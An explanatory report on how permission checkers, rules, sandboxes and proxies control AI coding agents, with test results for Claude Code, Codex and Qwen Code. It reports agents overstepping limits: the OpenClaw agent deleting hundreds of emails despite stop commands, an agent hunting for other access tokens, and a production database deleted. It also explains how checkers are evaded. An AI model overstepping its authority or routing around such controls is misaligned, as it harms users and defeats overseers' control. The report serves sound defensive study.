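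### Fitting a real curve

Ordinary review logs aren't enough to estimate the curve, because they rarely show which cases were bad. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, among people reviewing code written by AI agents, approvals rose over time while comments fell by 28%. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on commenting. This looks more like habit than well-earned trust, but the study could not rule out trust.

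Breast screening records come much closer to what is needed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used records of 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women in England. The software logged the time of each decision, so the researchers could count how many cases an expert had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They could also identify cancers the experts had probably missed, which were those diagnosed within three years of a clear screening result. For about half the women, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, which helped separate the effect of a case's position in the batch from differences between the women.

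The share of cancers that experts detected did not change over 200 cases. But they got faster, from about 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests (4.7% at the start and 3.2% by the 200th case), mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts applied a stricter criterion for recall while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue held steady. In a similar Norwegian study, detected cancers fell by 0.2 per thousand women, or about 5%, over the first 100 cases, but the study had no data on missed cancers.

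This is evidence against any model that assumes steep fatigue, but it doesn't refute Turan's model for permission prompts. The experts were highly trained, chose their own breaks and had no other task, whereas a developer answering prompts is usually in the middle of other work. The study does show that the curve has to be measured separately for each kind of work.

For permission prompts, the equivalent would be an experiment that plants several dangerous commands at random points in each person's session and records breaks and refusals of harmless commands. If people catch about 17% of the dangerous commands, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 220 planted commands for each stretch of the session, and more if each person reviews several. Planting more commands per person makes the study cheaper but also makes danger more common, which may keep people more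 alert than they would be at work.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe a system that checks whether a person's recent decisions were right, rather than assuming a fixed curve, and sends that person fewer cases when their record gets worse. To simulate the decline, they used the records of nine real people labelling photographs who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Because they selected these people for their decline, the records don't show how common it is.

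A system like this can track a reviewer whose performance recovers after lunch, which Turan's formula cannot do. But it learns about a reviewer only from the cases it sends them, and only once someone finds out whether the answers were right. For photographs with known labels, this feedback is immediate. For shell commands, it would probably have to come from planted commands whose correct answers are already known.

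## How machine-applied controls on AI agents work

The filter in Turan's model gives each action one risk score. In a working agent, an action usually has to pass several controls, which check different things using different information. Suppose a user asks an agent to upload a finished report to the company's internal drive. The upload fails, so the agent proposes to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic describes a similar internal incident, in which its permission checker blocked the action and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

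### An instruction is not a limit

Telling an agent at the start not to publish anything may not be enough to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue relied on a similar instruction while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate its owner's email account. Yue directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, according to Krebs on Security (2026). She asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

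The agent began deleting messages anyway. In a screenshot Willison describes, Yue tells the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03, and it carries on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. Compaction dropped her instruction. A mail connection that let the agent read messages but not delete them would still have prevented deletions, because that limit does not depend on what remains in the conversation.

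A model can also fail to follow instructions that are still in its context. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. Together they permitted 78% of the openly dangerous operations. One model treated the bare request "please execute this" as approval. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable.

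Claude Code's auto mode, in which the permission checker replaces most prompts, makes limits stated in conversation slightly more effective. If a user writes "don't push", the checker treats this as a reason to block attempts to send code to a shared repository. But the checker rereads the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the limit, as it removed Yue's. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the software applies regardless of what the conversation contains.

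### A check on every access

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for the mechanism that decides what a program may access. The program must not be able to bypass the mechanism or alter it, and the mechanism must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists the first requirement as a design principle called "complete mediation", which requires a check on every access to every object. Another of its principles is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so the system refuses anything nobody has considered.

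*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) lists complete mediation among the principles that "failed to thrive". Agents make it even harder to achieve because they can reach the same result by many routes. When a check blocks one command, an agent may try another without intending to evade the check.

An agent that can edit files might also edit its own controls. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checker therefore ignores checker settings stored in the project folder, because downloaded code could otherwise add rules there approving its own actions. The checker also reviews edits to certain protected folders, even if the user has allowed edits in general. Jing's system keeps its rules, decision program and log where the agent cannot write.

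### Fixed rules

Claude Code first runs the publishing command through any scripts that the organisation has written to inspect actions, then checks it against deny rules, ask rules and allow rules, in that order. The first matching rule applies. A deny rule blocks the command without a prompt. An ask rule produces a permission prompt, even in auto mode. An allow rule normally lets the command run without going through the checker.

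The order in which software checks its lists of rules can change the outcome. A developer might set one rule that allows all commands of the version-control program `git` and another that requires a prompt before `git push`. Claude Code would show the prompt, because it checks ask rules before allow rules. The software described in Docker's *Permissions* checks allow rules first, so the same two rules would let the push run without a prompt.

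Fixed rules give the same command the same result every time, and anyone can read the rule to find out why. They are also narrow, because they mostly compare text. A rule against `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule against the code-sharing site's own program would not stop a Python script from uploading the report. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

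Allow rules can approve more than their author meant. For example, `devbox run` starts another command inside a development environment, so a rule allowing everything that begins with `devbox run` also allows any deletion command that follows it. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those for any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker. Narrower rules still apply unless the user chooses to send every shell command to the checker.

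On a personal computer, an installed extension that Anthropic calls a mod can approve an action that a deny rule blocks. By default, it cannot do this on a machine with company-managed settings.

### A proxy between agent and tools

Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI models tools such as "send email" or "delete file". A proxy can sit between the agent and these tools and check each request before passing it on. Yan built such a proxy to accompany the experiment on standing permission rules.

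Yan's proxy uses a language model to label each tool when the agent first discovers it. The labels describe what the tool does, whether it handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Each label can have an allow, ask or deny rule, and if several rules apply, the proxy applies the strictest. A tool for publishing documents might have a label with an ask rule, so the agent would need the user's approval to use it.

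The proxy labels the tool and does not examine the individual request, so it treats publishing a confidential report the same as publishing a lunch menu. It also relies on the tool's name and description, which come from an outside provider and could be misleading. Finally, it covers only the requests that pass through it, so if the agent publishes the report with a shell command, a proxy for MCP tools never receives the request.

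Jing's system controls individual actions more precisely. The agent can submit an action as a form, with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths, so the software doesn't have to interpret shell code. An approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and it works only once. Jing added both conditions after tests broke earlier versions. One version approved only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. A similar weakness would affect the report if approval to publish a harmless summary also covered a different file with the same name.

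### The permission checker

If no rule settles the matter, auto mode decides whether the action needs the checker. Most file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without it, partly because version control makes the edits easy to review and undo. A command that publishes a report goes to the checker.

The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent might argue persuasively that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which may contain prompt injections (instructions an attacker has planted to take control of the agent). When Anthropic tried including both kinds of text, the checker became worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request.

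In the report example, the checker receives the user's request to use the internal drive, the agent's command to use it, and the later command to publish the report on a public site. It does not need the error message, because the user never mentioned a public site. In other cases, the missing information matters. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the checker cannot determine whether the agent found the number in a search or invented it.

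At launch, the checker decided in two stages. In the first, a model gave a quick yes-or-no verdict under instructions to err towards blocking. The second stage ran only if the first flagged the action, and it examined the same information using step-by-step reasoning. This saves time and computation because most actions clear the first stage.

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags a share H₁ of dangerous actions, and the second flags a share H₂ of those, the overall catch rate is H₁ × H₂. The second stage can therefore clear harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it cannot catch dangerous ones that the first stage missed. This is why Anthropic set the first stage's threshold for flagging actions so low.

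The checker's instructions have an order of their own:

1. Hard-deny rules block an action even if the user asked for it.
2. Soft-deny rules also block, but the next two steps can override them.
3. Allow rules make exceptions for routine actions.
4. A specific request from the user clears any remaining soft block.

A user authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, by writing "force-push this branch" but not by writing "clean up the repo". A hard-deny rule blocks sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to publish them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

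Certain critical locations, such as the user's whole home folder, have separate protection against deletion. Auto mode never automatically approves a command that would delete one, and by default it does not let the checker decide.

The long soft-deny list includes releasing software to customers, merging a code change that no person has approved, and disabling a test that guards a security feature. Administrators can add rules in ordinary prose, which makes the policy easy to adapt but also easy to damage. An administrator who writes a new hard-deny list without the entry `"$defaults"` discards the built-in rule against sending data outside. Anthropic has also changed the defaults, which at launch blocked agents from sending changes straight to a project's main branch but now generally allow it.

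### After a refusal

The agent usually learns which rule it broke. At launch, Anthropic also told it to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In the report example, it might retry the internal drive or ask the user for another location. If the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action Claude Code asked about.

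The cap matters because an agent can keep trying after a refusal. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker let through 11% of dangerous commands. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 30% for three attempts (1 − 0.89³) and 90% for 20. Real attempts at the same thing tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers these figures, but an agent that learned from each refusal might raise them.

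The fallback also returns the decision to a human reviewer, whom auto mode was supposed to relieve. Testers in the same experiment approved 85% of the dangerous commands that the checker blocked. However, they did not know that a checker had blocked them, so a user who has just seen auto mode pause may look more carefully.

Some runs have no user to ask. At launch, Anthropic's auto mode ended such a run once the agent reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying other approaches at the point where an attended one would have to stop and ask.

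Controls can also miss problems when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, whose only instructions come from the first. A checker that monitored only the subagent would treat every task as if the user had requested it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, checks each action the subagent takes, and reviews the whole job at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

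### The sandbox and the agent's credentials

A sandbox limits what any command can reach once it runs, without checking whether the report should be public. The operating system enforces this limit on every program the command starts. A deny rule for a folder of secrets may not stop a Python script from opening a file there, but a sandbox that excludes the folder will.

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network access by default. An agent that needs access has to list the sites along with the command, and in auto mode the checker reviews both together. If the checker approves, the sandbox opens those sites for that one command. If the agent's publishing command lists no sites, the command can't connect, even if every earlier control missed it.

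The sandbox's weakness is that it checks where the agent sends data but not why. If a team allows a code-sharing site so that developers can store ordinary code, the sandbox will also let the agent publish a confidential report there. Preventing that requires another control that checks what the agent is sending and who will be able to read it.

The agent's credentials also limit what it can do. A site that requires a login will reject the report if the agent has no account there. But agents sometimes look for other credentials when their own don't work. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An agent confined to an environment that contains only the internal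 drive's password can't find any other credentials.

### Spending limits, rate limits and logs

The controls described so far check one action at a time, but some harm comes from repetition. A rule that allows purchases applies to the hundredth purchase just as it does to the first, so limiting the total requires software that keeps a running count. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) recommend that designers pay more attention to attacks that use up a person's money or paid AI allowance.

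A rate limit can reduce harm without any judgement about whether an action is wise. Had Yue's mail service limited the agent to 20 deletions an hour, most of the messages would still have been there when she reached the computer. A rate limit would also help in an incident like the one at Anthropic in which an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. It would not prevent the leak of the report, because publishing the report once is enough to leak it.

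After a leak, logs can show which file left the company and when, so that someone can remove it or change any exposed passwords. But logs may be incomplete. When Jing had two processes write to the system's log at once, it lost about 10% of the records without reporting an error, and with eight processes it lost 31%. Claude Code's list of recent refusals also leaves out actions blocked because the checker failed to return a verdict.

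### OpenAI's Codex and the choice of boundary

A sandbox is the first control on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access and can normally change files only in the current workspace. Anything it does inside the sandbox runs without review. To publish the report, it would have to request permission to go outside the sandbox.

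When a Codex agent asks to act outside its sandbox, the request goes to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional setting that sends the request to a second Codex agent, which approves or denies it. The paper gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The original agent found a safer path in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

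The reviewer therefore approved about 99% of requests. Neither this rate nor the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users measures how many bad requests got through.

The Codex reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's checker. It can read relevant output from the agent's tools and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It could therefore find out where a job number came from. This access also exposes the reviewer to text written by an attacker or by an agent trying too hard to finish its task. OpenAI's testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, though Trębacz and colleagues do not say that such text was the cause.

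After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may deny it again.

The two designs leave different gaps. If a Codex agent deletes a folder of unsaved work inside its workspace, it has not crossed the boundary, so the reviewer never receives the case. Claude Code sends many such deletions to its checker after looking up whether any unsaved work would be lost. But when Claude Code runs without its optional sandbox, nothing underneath the checker limits the damage from a wrong approval.

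### Predictable rules and flexible judgement

Progent, one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, uses fixed rules that can cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. For example, a rule might allow the agent to upload files only to the internal drive. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so text in a document can't override it, however it is worded. But someone has to list the acceptable destinations beforehand, and a colleague's new shared folder would be blocked until someone added it.

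A model can handle the new folder, and it can also consider more than the wording of a command. For example, if an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic instructs its checker to evaluate what the script does. Trębacz and colleagues write that this approach "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined at launch, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. A fixed rule against force-pushes cannot make this mistake because it doesn't depend on what the user wanted, but it also blocks force-pushes that the user did want.

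Michael and Roesner checked whether 21 systems demand little effort from users, define their rules formally and enforce them predictably. None did all three. With the five commercial products they tried, users usually had to choose between answering frequent prompts and relying on a model whose decisions they could hardly inspect or control.

Anderson's third requirement also separates the two approaches, because nobody can fully analyse a language model that acts as a checker. But a person could read in a day Jing's decision program and its supporting code, which total 1,635 lines and include 17 rules. Tests still found four defects that no design review had caught, so even a control small enough to check completely needs someone to check it.

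### When the control itself breaks down

A control can also fail to reach any decision, because a server is down or a command is too complicated to interpret. Designers then have to choose whether to block the action, allow it or ask someone. The systems above make different choices at different points:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's checker returns no verdict | The action does not run |
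| Yan's proxy cannot label a tool with confidence | The user gets a prompt |
| No fixed rule in Claude Code matches a command | A later control decides |
| Claude Code cannot review a subagent's finished work | The first agent gets the results, with a note to verify them |

Blocking is the safest choice for the report because nobody can reliably take it back once strangers have copied it. But blocking also means that a fault in the control stops useful work. If a company's network equipment cuts off the checker's replies, Claude Code can refuse one action after another, and a frustrated user may turn auto mode off.

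Asking the user avoids that, but it adds prompts when the software has the least information about the risk. Letting the subagent's results through is easier to justify because they are only information. If the first agent acts on them, for example by publishing a file, that action still has to pass the usual checks.

Fixed lists involve the same choice, though less obviously. A list of forbidden sites lets the report go to any site that nobody thought to forbid, while a list of permitted sites blocks it unless the destination is listed. OpenAI says it combines the two for its own staff, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code has a stricter mode for unattended work, which refuses nearly everything that would otherwise need an approval prompt.

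## Tests of machine-applied controls on AI agents

An engineer can often work out beforehand what a sandbox will stop. A permission checker relies on a model's judgement, so researchers have to test it on actions they already know it should allow or block. In tests published in 2026, the checkers in commercial coding agents missed from less than 1% to 93% of the actions they should have blocked. Much of this spread arises because some tests used commands that look dangerous on their own, while others used ordinary commands that did more than the user intended.

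### Anthropic's launch figures

At launch, Anthropic tested auto mode's checker on three collections of actions:

| Actions | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Bad actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Bad actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

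The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had flagged.

A false-block rate of 0.4% still produces more false blocks than correct ones when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. The checker stops about eight of them and blocks 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks are mistakes. Users can tolerate this because the agent usually has to retry only once after a block, and the session continues.

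The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. With only 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The collection contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed, which a checker might also find harder to catch. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

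### Requests that leave the limits open

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves something else unspecified, such as which objects the agent may touch.

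Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the checker. Those 93 were edits to files inside the project folder, which the checker doesn't review. When the usual command for deleting old files wasn't available, agents often edited the file that recorded their state, which had the same effect. Among the 160 actions the checker evaluated, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

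The benchmark was deliberately hard, and the paper presents its result as reflecting a different workload from Anthropic's, not as contradicting the 17%. But vague requests are common in real work, and agents tend to guess what they mean. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 operations tasks, each written in 32 versions that varied how clearly the request named the action and its target, and how far a mistake would spread. With approval prompts switched off, agents went beyond the intended target or scope in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets led them to act on the wrong object. Hints that a mistake would reach a shared production system made them barely less likely to act.

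The paper cites an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent reportedly working on a task in the test environment deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the test environment, but the instruction did not confine the agent to it.

### Three products on the same tasks

Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran AmPermBench in November on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They recorded every action that an agent sent to its checker, along with the verdict. An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything that the benchmark's answer key doesn't allow. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose, and the answer key allows only the user's own.

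Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 37% of authorised ones. Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and blocked 31%, and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and blocked 10%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, and Qwen Code's and Codex's blocked authorised actions slightly more often. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell the two kinds of action apart, was therefore close to zero on these tasks.

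Claude Code's 54% miss rate is lower than the 70% from April, but it is based on only 24 actions, and its confidence interval of 35% to 72% includes the April figure. The checker's verdict on the same action can also change between runs. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the next.

The agents also ran 244 tasks containing text that an attacker had planted. These tasks produced no out-of-scope actions, but the checkers still blocked 12% of authorised actions for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

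### A better model or more information

Stronger models did not improve the checkers' judgement in a test by Yang and colleagues, who sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from each product's own supplier. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code does not run an action without a verdict from its checker. On the tasks with planted text, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

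A test that counts only blocked actions can make a control look effective even when it blocks most permitted actions too. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of 160 permission decisions, half of them on forbidden operations. The researchers asked a small model to set out its findings in a structured form, and 117 to 124 of its answers were unusable in each run. Because the software blocks an operation when it can't read the answer, at most two of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but so did at most 13 of the 80 permitted ones. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, every answer was usable and 68 or 69 of the permitted operations went through.

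Adding another checker can block many more permitted requests than forbidden ones. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, the best model that Jing and colleagues tested wrongly approved only one of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring a second model's approval removed that error but also blocked 171 permitted requests that the first model had approved.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving the checker more information about the objects involved, using one checking procedure with nine models in ten settings. The average miss rate was 58% without this information, 62% when the models could read the output of the agent's tools, and 59% when they could also see each object's owner and current status. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The extra information didn't reduce misses overall, probably because knowing that a file belongs to a colleague matters only if the user has ruled out colleagues'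 files.

### Telling the checker what is allowed

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Yang and colleagues therefore added a statement of the permitted scope to each request. For the file deletion, it allowed only files in the development environment that belonged to the user and to one named component. It gave conditions and did not list the files. The checkers then judged the same actions again:

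| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers had gained sensitivity and had not merely become stricter. (The fall in Codex's false blocks could be chance, with p = 0.057.)

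Some of the remaining misses came from job cancellations. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that can't read the agent's earlier search results can't tell whose job it is. Across the ten settings, with the scope stated but no tool output, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, about as many as under the original requests. When they also had tool output, they missed 4%. Tool output hadn't helped without a stated scope. Giving it to the checker also creates a risk, since it may contain planted instructions.

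Codex had a different problem, because its reviewer approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. The reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium risk, usually explaining that the action was reversible or small. A fixed rule blocking every action with a low authorisation rating would have reduced misses in that run from 22 to 6. Such a rule might also block more authorised actions, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

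When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. Under the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that finished in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Most of the benefit therefore came from stating the scope, not from the checker. But an instruction can drop out of a long conversation, as Summer Yue's did, so the checker is still needed to catch any out-of-scope actions that follow.

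These are best-case figures because Yang and colleagues took each scope statement from the answer key, so it was complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken statements. All the misses come from one benchmark, which was built around missing limits.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a similar result from quite different materials. Beno, whose company makes approval software for agents, tested 23 models on invented actions under general rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. The models first received a one-sentence definition of each rule, then the definition with examples of what the rule did and didn't cover. Adding examples raised every model's catch rate, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false alarms for 21 of the 23. With one model, the catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions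 interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. However, the AI models that wrote the examples also labelled the test actions, so some of the gain may reflect their shared way of reading the rules.

False alarms add up quickly when software checks many rules at once. If each of 23 rules wrongly fires on 2.5% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, 44% of those actions trigger at least one rule. An organisation that keeps adding rules to a checker may make it unusable, even if each rule works well alone.

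### Why the same checker looks good in one test and poor in another

In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's checker blocked 89% of plainly dangerous commands but missed about half of the out-of-scope actions in November. Codex's results vary even more between tests. According to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), OpenAI found that its reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections and 90.3% of invented overeager actions, but it missed 93% of the out-of-scope actions in the test by Yang and colleagues. OpenAI used invented cases, including unintended data transfers and weakened security, because its own traffic contains few dangerous ones.

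A checker's standing rules can cover a command that wipes a home folder, because that is dangerous in nearly any conversation. But a command that cancels job 4127 is fine if the job belongs to the user and harmful if it belongs to a colleague whose work the user never meant to touch. If neither the command nor the conversation shows whose job it is, the checker can't distinguish the two cases and must either block both or allow both. A stronger model wouldn't solve this, because it would have the same information.

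This still counts as the checker's mistake even though nobody told it the limit, because the colleague loses the work either way. The software could ask the user before acting on a target that the user never named. That would bring back some prompts, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many, but the user would know the answer, which is an advantage people have over any checker. The prompt would have to show whose job it is, since the user may not recognise a job by its number.

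### Harm that the command does not show

A checker can also miss a danger when it lies in the code that a command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary build files and then rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and a faulty version could make it erase the source code.

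Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated container without network access. Caper records what changed, which protected files the command read and where the command tried to connect. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

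The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Within Claude Code, replacing the built-in checker with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. False blocks on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Both versions used an agent and a judging model from companies other than Anthropic, so 62.7% is not the rate for auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

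Having a model predict a command's effects from the code worked less well than observing them. With prediction, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the model blocked 62% of the matching safe tasks because it couldn't reliably predict what the tools would do. The standalone version of Caper, which used observed effects, let 7.8% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 1% of the safe ones.

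This approach works only for effects that the system can undo. It cannot undo a sent email or a change to a remote database, so the test run has no network access. A malicious tool might also run harmlessly during the test and do damage later.

### Results from real work

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use, which avoids the problem of invented tasks. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity. Anthropic had a model score each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for severity, the cut-off for serious harm, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

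Users chose their own mode, only flagged sessions counted, and using a model as the grader may have favoured auto mode. In auto mode, the checker has already blocked the harms that models easily detect. The remaining harm is more likely to be the kind that models miss, such as an agent exceeding a limit the user never stated, so the grader may miss it too. Manual sessions have no such filter, so the grader would find a larger share of the harm in them. This could explain part of the gap between the modes, but nobody has measured how much. Human graders could find out by checking a sample from each group.

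After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in a retest by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Text planted in what an agent reads can still defeat a checker, so isolation remains necessary. OpenAI likewise tells Codex users that automatic review should complement good sandbox design.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Clear limits improve a checker's decisions, but someone has to set them. Yan's August 2026 experiment tested whether ordinary users would set them, by having 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. One group wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for kinds of action such as reading private data. The others either approved every action or answered only the prompts that an automated reviewer escalated.

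After adjusting for differences between actions and for the order in which they appeared, Yan found that the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, the first difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the second narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

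Requiring people to approve every action did not reliably block more overreach than using the automated reviewer. People blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions with manual approval and 53.9% with the automated reviewer. Yan reports no direct test of this difference, but the published counts allow a rough one: participants approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions in the manual group and 142 of 308 in the automated group. Treating every decision as independent, which probably overstates the precision, gives an interval from about 3 points in favour of the automated reviewer to 14 points in favour of manual approval.

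The standing rules gave weak protection mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of them, which left those decisions for later. Only 16 of the 140 rules were "never". Those stopped 31 overreaching actions without relying on anyone's attention, but also blocked 11 necessary ones. For private data, "never" would have stopped all the overreach without interfering with the day's tasks. Participants couldn't know that beforehand, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

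Among people whose rule was "ask", 15 of 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions when prompted, compared with 12 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the people most opposed had already chosen "never" and saw no prompt. Counting everyone with standing rules, the assistant read the transactions of 17 out of 35 people (49%, compared with 35% in the other group). In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule had said before the task that the assistant should never take that kind of action, and in 24 of them the participant approved it anyway.

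Yan assigned the original participants to the three groups at random, but added later recruits only to the group with standing rules. The pattern was much the same among the original 94 participants, although only 16 of them had written rules. The day was also simulated, so nobody risked real money or private messages.

Firmer rules would still depend on software to apply them correctly. In a separate test, Yan used 120 real tools to evaluate the language model that categorizes an agent's tools for such rules. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the 14% to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

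The automated reviewer in the experiment escalated all seven overreaching actions and only three of the 11 necessary ones. If the software had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped every overreach, but the user would not have had a ride to the airport.

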